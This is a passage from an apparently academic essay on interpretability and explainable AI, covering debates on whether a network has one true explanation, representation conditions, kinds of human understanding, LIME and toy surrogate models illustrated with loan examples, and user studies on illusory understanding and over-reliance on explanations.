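Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and that this is the single correct target for explanations of the network. They adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that our best theories' success in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue that a network's success with new data would be a miracle if its internal structures corresponded to nothing in the world. They also argue that a researcher's explanation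 could not, short of a miracle, correctly predict what happens at each layer, including under intervention, unless it roughly matched the ur-explanation.

Successful predictions are stronger evidence for an explanation when wrong explanations rarely succeed. But three wrong explanations fit the three-neuron network perfectly, and some methods find seemingly good explanations of random networks. Successful predictions are good evidence when researchers have ruled out such cases, but even then they don't show that only one explanation is correct. A realist can accept Méloux and colleagues' milder point that even if a network has one true algorithm, we can't claim to have found it until the evidence rules out the others.

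Williams and colleagues doubt that we should expect to find one true way to divide a network into parts. Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Depending on the settings, it may find a few broad features or many narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting, and often treat it as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. The best way to divide a network may depend on whether we want to control it, detect deception or understand how it deals with new inputs.

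They are right about feature splitting if the broad and narrow features are compatible. One analysis might find a feature for red, and another might find separate features for scarlet and crimson. Both can be correct, and which is more useful depends on the question, as it did with the pigeon that pecked at red cards. But "the network first adds a and b" and "the network first adds b and c" are not two levels of description. If both are meant to describe the only intermediate step, at least one is false, whatever the purpose of the explanation.

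Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that purposes matter. They agree that we can interpret a network only to a chosen degree of precision, and that guaranteeing a system's safety requires more precision than steering it roughly. They add that researchers can't avoid making assumptions. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that few features are active at once and that they combine by addition. There can still be facts about what a network does at each step, but a list of features partly reflects the tool that produced it.

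### Vehicles and contents

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern of activity inside a network and for the thing in the input that the pattern responds to, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, and its content, what that state represents. In the two-neuron network, the vehicle is the combination (n₁ + 3n₂)/4 and the content is a + b.

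Finding the part of a network that carries a representation doesn't show what that part represents. If a and b were equal in every input we tried, the neurons that we think hold a + b might instead hold 2a, and every swap would come out the same. To tell the two apart, we would have to try inputs in which a and b differ. Friedman and Duede mention a real case involving a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers got very different results depending on whether they classified its representations of the board in terms of black and white or in terms of one's own turn and the opponent's.

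Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents some property:

- the activity carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information, so removing it makes performance worse;
- the activity can misrepresent the property, so that if we insert the pattern for a property the input lacks, the network behaves as if the input had it.

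The interchange intervention on the adding network tests the last condition. We made the neurons hold 9 when a + b was 3, and the network computed the rest as if a + b were 9. The probe on the random version of BERT shows why information alone is not enough. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses a slightly different list of four conditions (information, exploitability, behaviour and role) and also argues that researchers can test them by probing a network's activity and intervening on it.

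There may also be vehicles whose content we can't express. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. We could find such a representation, measure when it is active, and change the model's behaviour by manipulating it, but still be unable to say what it represents. Whether trained models contain any is an open question. If they do, we could still state rules about how changes in the vehicle affect the output, which is enough for a minimal explanation by Woodward's standard, but we couldn't say what the model was responding to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it essential to the field that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, but they offer this as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

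### The need for behaviour

Friedman and Duede object to using internal evidence alone to decide whether a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that any such state is a belief. But other states may have the same features. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Like a belief, an acceptance can guide what someone does in many situations, and it has to fit reasonably well with other things they accept.

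We can tell beliefs from acceptances by seeing what happens when circumstances change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones is too crude to detect this difference. It might even be tracking something close to truth, such as what experts generally believe. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying behaviour in many realistic settings, varying both the evidence and the stakes, and to use internal methods as part of that investigation. They call this ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis and compare it to an argument in neuroscience that we can't understand the brain without studying behaviour.

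Their argument is convincing for beliefs, because whether a state is a belief depends partly on how it works across many situations. It is less clear that every mechanistic explanation needs such a wide range of evidence. Researchers need varied images to find out whether some neurons detect curves, but they don't have to change what is at stake for the network.

Even so, mechanistic research already depends on behaviour. An interchange intervention takes place inside a network, but we judge it by the output. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers can also use behaviour to find what needs explaining, and that unusual inputs and characteristic errors can suggest which algorithm a network uses. If a network makes mistakes only when a + b is above 100, whatever c is, we have good reason to look for a + b inside it. But when a network never makes mistakes, we can't tell from its answers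 which two numbers it adds first.

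## What does it take to understand an AI system?

Even a correct description of how a network works is no use to someone who can't follow it. Understanding is a state of a person, so we need to ask what a person must gain from an explanation as well as whether it is accurate. What they must gain depends largely on what they are trying to understand.

Sara wants to understand why the bank refused her. Philosophers call this understanding-why, and it concerns a single fact. The developer who maintains the bank's model needs objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole system or subject. The developer must know what the formula takes into account, how its terms combine, and how it would treat unusual applicants. The loan officer may need only functional understanding, which means knowing what the model is for, what to type into each field, and roughly which applications succeed. Psychologists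 contrast functional understanding with understanding a mechanism. For example, we can explain an alarm clock's beep mechanistically, by the closing of a circuit, or functionally, by its owner's wish to get up at seven.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale. Someone who understands why the bank refused Sara can say what it would have done if she had earned or saved more. That takes some knowledge of how the model works, at least for applicants like her. Páez thinks much less of functional understanding, which in machine learning tends to mean knowing which inputs go with which outputs. Someone who settles for it treats the model as an oracle. A model that was accurate in the past may fail when new applicants differ from those in its training data, and its record of accuracy does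 not help us decide who is to blame for a harmful decision. These are good reasons for the bank's developers to want more than functional understanding. They matter less to a loan officer, as long as someone else at the bank understands the model and the officer knows when to ask.

### Knowing an explanation by heart

Suppose the bank sends Sara a letter with its formula, the threshold of 100 and her score of 90. Her brother Leo memorizes the letter but can't read formulas. He knows a true explanation of the refusal, from a reliable source, yet he doesn't know whether an income of 45 would have helped. Páez similarly describes a man who has often heard in serious media that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if there were a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's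 in 1883.

Several philosophers would say that such people have not grasped how things depend on one another. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding involves grasping how the parts of something relate to each other and perhaps to the whole. Leo can repeat a sentence about income, savings and postcode but does not see how they are connected. This seems right, but "grasping" is a metaphor, and we need to know how it differs from remembering more sentences. If Leo also memorised "with an income of 45, the bank would have approved her", he could answer one more question, but he still wouldn't understand the refusal.

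Other philosophers therefore look at what a person can do. According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. Leo fails the last test however much he memorises, because we can always ask about an applicant he hasn't heard of. Henk de Regt describes scientific understanding as a skill too. A scientist who knows a theory must also be able to use it, for instance to build a simplified model of a particular phenomenon, which takes judgement about what to leave out.

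Building on de Regt's work, Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that people understand a model if they can use it successfully, manipulate it, and reason correctly about what it would do in other circumstances. How much understanding they need depends on their aims. A developer may want to find faults, while an applicant wants to change the decision. Páez adds that people must be able to connect the inputs and outputs with things they recognise in the world. A programmer who could predict every output from columns labelled x1, x2 and x3 would not understand the bank's model without knowing that the columns stood for income, savings and postcode.

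Success alone is too easy a test of understanding, since Sara could get a loan by following the advice to earn 45 and still know nothing about the model. Correct reasoning about other cases is a better test, but it isn't conclusive. If Leo had a table of the bank's decisions on a million possible applicants, he could answer almost any question about what the bank would have done without understanding the model. His lack of understanding would show if we asked what would happen if the bank doubled the weight it gives to savings. He couldn't use the table to work that out, though the developer could answer at once. The best evidence of understanding is an ability that a person could hardly have without grasping how the parts of the model depend on one another.

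### Six kinds of ability

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose that the field think of understanding in terms of abilities. They want a concept that makes sense to all the disciplines involved and distinguishes the kinds of understanding that different people need. Researchers should also be able to measure it, and it should clarify how understanding contributes to aims such as fairness. They group the relevant abilities into six clusters, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

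| Ability | What it involves | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | The officer knows that 90 is a score, not a percentage |
| Assessing | Judging whether an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | An auditor notices that postcodes should not count |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | A broker expects a refusal for an income of 30 and savings of 5 |
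| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to reach a goal | Sara saves another ten thousand |
| Explaining | Stating causes, or how the parts work together | The officer tells Sara how her income and savings produced her score |
| Designing | Specifying the parts a system needs and how to combine them | The developer writes an accurate formula without postcodes |

The abilities are only loosely ordered. Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level, and note that people can have a more demanding ability without the easier ones. An engineer might be able to explain how a diagnostic model reached its output but lack the medical knowledge to assess that output. Designing, the most demanding ability, requires someone to specify how the system works. Training a neural network does not count, so the people who built a network may lack this form of understanding.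 Speith and colleagues interpret Rudin's call for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions as a demand that somebody have it.

The scheme is useful mainly because it makes vague demands specific. The proposal for the EU's AI Act called for "sufficient understanding" of AI systems without saying what that meant for each person. In an example from Speith and colleagues, an AI system ranks job applicants, and a company rejects one called April. An explanation that helps April may be useless to an auditor or a developer, because they need it for different tasks. To find out whether the system treated her fairly, April needs to assess whether characteristics such as her sex influenced the result. An external auditor needs to assess the statistics for all applicants and predict that the system will go on meeting the chosen standard of fairness. If the system turns out to be unfair, a developer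 needs to be able to intervene.

One objection is that people can perform well without understanding, as Leo does when he recites the letter. If a bank refused nine in ten applicants, someone who always answered "refuse" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting and lucky guessing don't count as explaining and predicting, and that researchers can expose both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or predict a range of altered cases. This is good practical advice, but we already need some idea of understanding to decide which performances count. Speith and colleagues accept that, on more demanding philosophical accounts, abilities are only fallible evidence of understanding. They want a concept that researchers can use, and for that it is enough that the evidence is usually good.

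### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) draws a simpler distinction between comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. An explanation can lead to either, and each can be shallow or deep.

One example is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles". It repeats a block of lines as long as a counter is above 0, and lowers the counter by 1 each time. A student with shallow comprehension knows that the lines repeat while the condition holds. A student with deep comprehension also sees that the repeated lines change the number the condition depends on, and notices that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the grammar takes deep enabledness, because the student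 has to rearrange the program.

Comprehension and enabledness don't always occur together. Native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" instead of "I read", but many couldn't explain the choice. A learner may know the rule and still get it wrong in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme cases of one without the other are rare, because using a skill flexibly in new situations generally requires comprehension. People who only memorise a series of steps tend to get stuck when the situation changes. Native speakers who can't explain the rule are an exception, because they still use the language flexibly.

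The statement "With an income of 45, you would have got the loan" enables Sara to act but gives her little comprehension of the model. The complete formula could give an applicant comprehension without enabling them to act, if they can't see which change would be easiest to make. Buschmeier and colleagues regard a fairly high degree of both as necessary for agency, roughly the ability to control one's situation and adapt to it. Sara needs both to contest a decision, because she has to know that her postcode counted against her and how to turn that fact into an objection.

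### Can people understand without an explanation?

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that there is no scientific understanding without explanation. Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, disagreed. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the night sky, perhaps without being able to put the reason into words. People also learn how a machine works by moving its levers and watching what happens.

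Similarly, a loan officer who has run hundreds of made-up applications through the bank's program may develop an accurate sense of what it will approve and why, even though nobody has explained the program to them. Strevens's supporters could reply that the officer has learned how the decision depends on the inputs, which is what an explanation would contain. Páez accepts that such knowledge can be put into words. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether something counts as an explanation before anyone has stated it. Letting people experiment with an AI system may therefore help them as much as giving them a written explanation.

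Páez, however, doubts that experimenting with a model's inputs leads to genuine reasoning about what would have happened, because people generalise from a few results when they should be reasoning from knowledge of how the model works. This is a risk if they try only a few similar cases, but someone who tests widely and checks their predictions can learn a great deal about how a model responds.

Páez has another reason for separating understanding from explanation. Philosophers of science traditionally define explanations as true, and Páez thinks that opaque models make true explanations of their decisions impossible, partly because training involves randomness. But once training is over, a typical classifier returns the same output for the same input, so we can check a modest claim such as "an income of 45 would have been enough" by running the model again. People usually can't follow a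 true account of a whole neural network, so a surrogate model gives them a partly false one that they can follow.

### Does understanding require truth?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding why something happened is factive, meaning that it can't be based on a false explanation. In his example, your house burns down because of faulty wiring, but you believe that vandals set fire to it, so you don't understand why it burned down. Páez counters with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to deny that the engineer understands why the bridge collapsed.

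Moderate defenders of factivity can accept this, because they require only the central parts of an explanation to be true. Newton's errors make no practical difference to bridges, but vandals and wiring are rival answers to what caused the fire. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that we can understand some things through models that are literally false, as long as they are "true enough" for the purpose. A subway map distorts distances and straightens tunnels, but it must still show the right stations and connections.

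Rudin holds surrogate models to a strict standard and says that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the opaque model perfectly, we could use the surrogate instead, so whenever we need both, the surrogate must get something wrong. This argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether the surrogate's mistakes are like Newton's or like blaming the vandals.

### A straight line through a curved model

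LIME, the method that fits a surrogate near a single input, illustrates the problem well. It makes altered copies of the input, for instance by changing the figures on a loan application or covering parts of a photograph in grey, and chooses the simple model g, usually a weighted sum, that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and f is the opaque model. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to the original input. A common choice is π(z) = exp(−d² / σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, so LIME tends to use fewer features.

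LIME then reports the features with the largest weights or, for a photograph, shows only the parts that mattered most. Even a correct report can leave much unexplained. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attribution map that highlights a person's teeth to explain why a model classified the person as a young adult. The viewer still has to guess whether the classification depended on the whiteness of the teeth or on the smile.

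To see what a straight line can get right and wrong, suppose a second lender offers subsidised loans for people on middle incomes. Its model approves at 100 and computes

score = 120 − (income − 60)² / 10 + savings

Sara, with an income of 40 and savings of 10, scores 120 − 40 + 10 = 90. If we keep her savings at 10 and write t for the change in her income, her score is

90 + 4t − t² / 10

We can now fit a line in the style of LIME. At incomes of 35, 40 and 45, the model returns 67.5, 90 and 107.5. If the middle case counts twice as much as each of the others, the best line is 88.75 + 4t. On this line, each extra thousand in income adds four points, and Sara needs about 2.8 thousand more to reach 100. The true figure is about 2.7 thousand, so she will get the loan if she follows the advice.

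The same line would badly mislead her brother Leo, who has an income of 75 and savings of 10 and gets a loan with a score of 107.5. If he applied Sara's explanation to himself, he would conclude that earning more could only help. At an income of 80, the line predicts a score of almost 249, but his actual score would fall to 90 and the lender would refuse him.

A badly chosen neighbourhood can also mislead Sara. With incomes of 20, 40 and 60, weighted as before, the best line is 70 + 4t. It correctly gives her four points for each thousand but puts her score at 70 and implies that she needs another 7.5 thousand. If we use incomes spread evenly from 30 to 90 and weight them equally, the best line is flat, so income appears to make no difference. Each line is the best fit to the cases that produced it. The lender's formula doesn't determine which cases to use, so people who receive such an explanation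 need to know where it applies. Páez quotes a warning from Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues that a local approximation is at best incomprehensible, and at worst misleading, to someone who doesn't know its limits.

### Surrogates as idealizations

Much of science relies on models that are false but useful. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it predicts the pressure of many gases well. Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealizations. The philosopher Will Fleisher argues that methods such as LIME idealize in a similar way. According to *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024), he argues this because these methods simplify, draw attention to the features that made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern among many.

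On Strevens's account, this works when an idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome, and so helps us see that it makes no difference. For example, interactions between gas particles hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature at low pressure and high temperature, so a model can leave them out. Sara's line leaves out the term t² / 10, which is worth less than one point for the small raise she needs. For a raise of 40, the term is worth 160 points, so leaving it out is no longer harmless. Fleisher's argument is a good answer to the view that a surrogate's errors automatically rule out understanding. But Sullivan points out that it shows only what methods like LIME aim to do, and we still have to check whether they succeed.

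Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, question whether the false part of an idealization adds anything to understanding even when it does succeed. Physicists can describe a gas more accurately with the equation

PV / NkT = 1 + B / V + C / V² + …

P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature and k a constant. The term with B accounts for interactions between pairs of particles, the term with C for interactions between three, and so on. When the volume is large, these terms nearly vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. So physicists can discover that the interactions don't matter without pretending that they don't exist. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that pretending only makes the calculation easier and makes it more noticeable that the interactions are irrelevant. They think noticeability has no value for understanding in itself,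 since mistakes can be just as noticeable as facts.

The same reasoning applies to Sara. She can see from the accurate formula, 90 + 4t − t² / 10, that the last term is tiny for a small raise. The line helps her because its slope is nearly right for incomes close to hers. It also falsely suggests that the lender uses a weighted sum, which doesn't help her.

Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a false simplification doesn't have value for understanding just because many people would never reach the truth without it. In their deliberately silly example, some people can accept that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by believing that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but we wouldn't call it a valuable piece of reasoning. The example effectively supports their claim, but it doesn't show that teachers or software should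 avoid simplifications, which Sullivan and Khalifa accept as a convenience.

Their argument does suggest a better way to present a surrogate. We could tell Sara that, between incomes of 35 and 45, each extra thousand adds three to five points. This is as easy to follow as the line, and it is true. But we could work out these limits only because we had the lender's formula. Physicists likewise know when the extra terms in their equation become small, but nobody can read the corresponding terms off a large neural network. We would have to run the network on many more inputs to find out where a surrogate stops working.

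### Separating idealization from deception

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan uses the case to show that we can't tell a good idealization from a bad one by asking whether it is false, since the ideal gas law is false too. Sullivan proposes a procedure for explainable AI with four stages:

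1. Purpose: decide what the explanation is for, and which facts about the model the purpose requires.
2. Practice: say what kind of idealization the method uses, and why it suits the purpose.
3. Ideals and rules: state what a good idealization of this kind must achieve, and turn that into a test.
4. Presentation: make sure that users know what the explanation is for and where its limits are.

An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together. For the third stage, Sullivan takes Strevens's idea that only irrelevant factors may be distorted and considers three possible rules. Let b be the opaque model and e the surrogate.

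- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: if we remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant, b still gives the same decision.
- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

The map rule is too weak in one respect, because a surrogate can match every decision and still give the wrong reasons, as "refuse renters" did. Elimination deals with the reasons, and we can test it one decision at a time. But the result depends on what replaces the removed feature, as it did with deleted pixels. Suppose an explanation of the second lender's decision tells Sara that only her income mattered. If we set her savings to 0, her score falls to 80 and the lender still refuses her, so the explanation passes. If we set them to 20, perhaps because that is the average, her score is 100 and the lender approves her, so the explanation fails. The prob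 rule may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but Sara wants the actual reason for her refusal rather than the most probable one.

Sullivan thinks LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of failing these tests. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the opaque model only about 85 per cent of the time. Other researchers built models whose most important feature was hidden from both methods. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, although tests that delete pixels from an image come close.

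Counterfactual explanations need the same scrutiny, even though each one is true of the model. A counterfactual that helps explain the model may be poor advice, and one that gives good advice may omit the main reason for a decision because the person can't change it. Sullivan considers this omission legitimate as long as the bank presents the counterfactual as advice, not as an explanation of the model's decision.

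Sullivan suggests using several surrogates when no single one is good enough. Chemists understand molecules using two models with contradictory assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. For the second lender, lines fitted near incomes of 40, 60 and 80 have slopes of about 4, 0 and −4, and together they show that the score rises and then falls. This works because we know where each line applies. If LIME and SHAP give conflicting explanations of the same decision, we need a rule for combining them, and there is no agreed rule. Seeing several explanations at once may also confuse non-specialists.

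### A simple model of the whole

Páez thinks that non-experts are often better served by a "toy surrogate model", a very simple model of the whole system, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. For the second lender, we could use "approve if income is from 43 to 77, otherwise refuse". Across all whole-number incomes from 30 to 90, each combined with savings of 0, 10 or 20, this rule gives the right decision for 171 of 183 applicants, or 93 per cent. It wrongly refuses someone with an income of 41 and savings of 20, but Leo could learn about the upper limit from this rule, which he could not do from Sara's line.

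Páez argues that toy surrogates fit neither of the two usual kinds of idealization. Scientists adopt some idealizations because a problem is too hard for now, and hope to remove them later. But if we removed every simplification from a surrogate, we would be left with the opaque model we were trying to understand. Other idealizations keep only the factors that made a difference. According to Páez, surrogates can't be of this kind either, because equally accurate surrogates may use different features, and there is no known truth we could use to choose between them. We should therefore judge surrogates by how well they help people use the model.

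Usefulness and truth are not as independent as the last step of this argument suggests, because the opaque model is itself the truth that a surrogate has to match. Two surrogates may agree with the model equally often on past applicants, but if one uses housing and the other uses income, we can change each feature separately and see which change affects the model's output. Páez's own standard requires this, since people who rely on the wrong feature will fail when they try to manipulate the model or reason about what it would have done.

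One of Páez's examples is a checklist for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers used data on 165,000 cases and found that a rule based only on age and previous failures to appear in court did as well as random forests (models that combine many decision trees) using 64 features. This result supports Rudin's view more than the use of surrogates, because a court that has such a checklist doesn't need the opaque model.

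In Páez's medical example, there is more reason to keep both. Researchers extracted a small decision tree from a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to decide how to change their habits, since it shows that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco can move a patient into the low-risk group. But the tree imitates the forest, so it shows which changes would probably alter the forest's classification, not which changes prevent diabetes.

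## How can one tell whether an explanation has produced understanding?

Leo memorised the bank's letter but still could not say whether a higher income would have helped Sara. If we asked him whether he understood the refusal, he might sincerely say yes. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often does not match their actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists as well as laypeople. People tend to stop asking questions once they feel that they understand, so an explanation that produces only that feeling may do more harm than no explanation.

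### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who published their experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then

1. rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener;
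2. wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them;
3. answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock;
4. read an expert's explanation.

Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, explain how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings dropped, because trying to explain a zip showed people that they knew less about it than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

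Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four suspected causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together, as Leo might if he can recite "income, savings, postcode". It is unclear when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas anyone can tell when they have named a capital city. Most people also rarely practise explaining complicated things.

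Part of the drop may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. People may therefore rate their functional understanding at first, and realise that the question is about the mechanism only when they start writing. Rozenblit and Keil's training with the scale should have reduced this confusion, but a loan officer who says "I understand the model" may mean only that they know how to use it, and may be right.

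### What each test can show

Researchers who want more than a self-rating can test people with a task. The five common tests measure different things, and people can pass each one without having the understanding it is meant to detect.

| Test | What passing can show | How to pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new case | Some objectual understanding of the model | Use common sense, or a feature that happens to correlate with the output |
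| Say what would change an output | Understanding-why, for that output | Repeat a counterfactual from the explanation |
| Spot the model's errors | A grasp of where the model fails | Know the subject well and ignore the model |
| Decide when to rely on the model | Functional understanding | Follow every output of a model that is usually right |
| Rate one's satisfaction | That the explanation seems clear or useful | Enjoy a fluent explanation |

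Users' satisfaction with an explanation is the easiest thing to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of understanding. In experiments by Warren and colleagues (2023), people used a system that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some saw counterfactual explanations, such as that a driver who had drunk less would have been under the limit. Others saw matching causal explanations, such as that heavy drinking had put the driver over the limit. People who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied and trusted the system more, but both kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of the system's decisions equally. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that counterfactuals explained the system better.

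### Confidence and accuracy

In van der Waa and colleagues' first insulin experiment, 45 people saw 18 pieces of advice and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new situations. Rules helped people name the decisive factor but did not help them predict the advice. Rules also made people feel they understood the system better than having no explanation did. The correlation between self-rated understanding and correct predictions was practically zero (−0.007), although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest correlation.

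The experiment also shows that people can answer test questions correctly by using common sense. People who saw no explanation named the decisive factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The factors included alcohol, exercise and lack of sleep, whose importance for insulin is fairly easy to guess. Such a test leaves less room for an explanation to improve people's scores.

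Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to Shapley values. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked features that lowered it. For one request, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 32 per cent. Forty people took part with a moderator watching, and another 107 took part online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

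| Stage | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of their understanding | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Shapley values made the online participants more confident in their understanding, but they finally rated it lower than they had before seeing any explanation. Writing an explanation themselves was enough to lower the moderated group's ratings, while most online participants lowered theirs only when they saw how badly they had done.

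The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to choose a new applicant's predicted risk from five ranges, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give an average of 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3, or about 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both did better than chance, but everyone had seen Shapley values before taking the test, so we can't tell how much the values helped. Some participants may have assumed that a bad credit history means a high risk.

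Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They noticed that features interacted but misjudged how much this mattered. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk. Participants who formed rules like this sometimes missed another relevant feature, such as gender. Some assumed that a feature must always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the system illogical when it did not. These are natural mistakes with Shapley values, which give each feature one number per case and do not show how the features combine.

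*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) compared how useful people thought explanations were with how well those people performed in tests. People wrongly believed that Shapley values told them how to change an outcome. Counterfactuals helped people see how to change an outcome, but made them worse at generalising to other cases. People who saw how the algorithm worked generalised much better than those who saw either kind of post hoc explanation.

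Readers can also understand everything an explanation states but misjudge what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people who misinterpreted this unstated information were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. Sara may understand that an income of 45 would have been enough, then confidently infer that her savings don't matter. To detect this, a test has to include questions that the explanation doesn't answer, with "I can't tell" as an option.

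### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that tested whether people do better with a simple model that they can see in full. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a model that used either two or eight features, and only some of them could see its formula. The rest had no model. For typical apartments, all versions of the model gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

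People who saw the formula with two features were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula, even when doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. With typical apartments, having any of the models helped, but people would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

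The most surprising result concerned a made-up apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, or $1.05 million for the three, and predicted a price of $1.5 million. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not. Those who saw the formula with two features gave an average price of $1.48 million. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had much the same result.

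The harm did not appear in the third experiment, in which people made their own estimate before seeing the model's. This experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.25 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, but not among people who saw a message saying the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange combination of rooms. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not measure attention directly.

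These experiments show that being able to work out a model's answer is different from noticing that the answer is absurd. The formula was completely faithful, and people could use it to reproduce the prediction of $1.5 million, but to reject that prediction they also had to think about what apartments are worth. The experiments don't show that clear models are generally worse.

### Following advice too often

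Explanations can also lead to over-reliance, or accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. In van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, another 45 people saw advice that was correct two-thirds of the time. During training they learned whether each decision was right. People who saw rules or examples then followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The result for rules was only just significant, and the researchers had excluded one participant whose answers affected the outcome.

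Even when an explanation does improve decisions, people may have become worse at recognising errors. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. Here is how a loan officer might do with and without explanations:

| | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |

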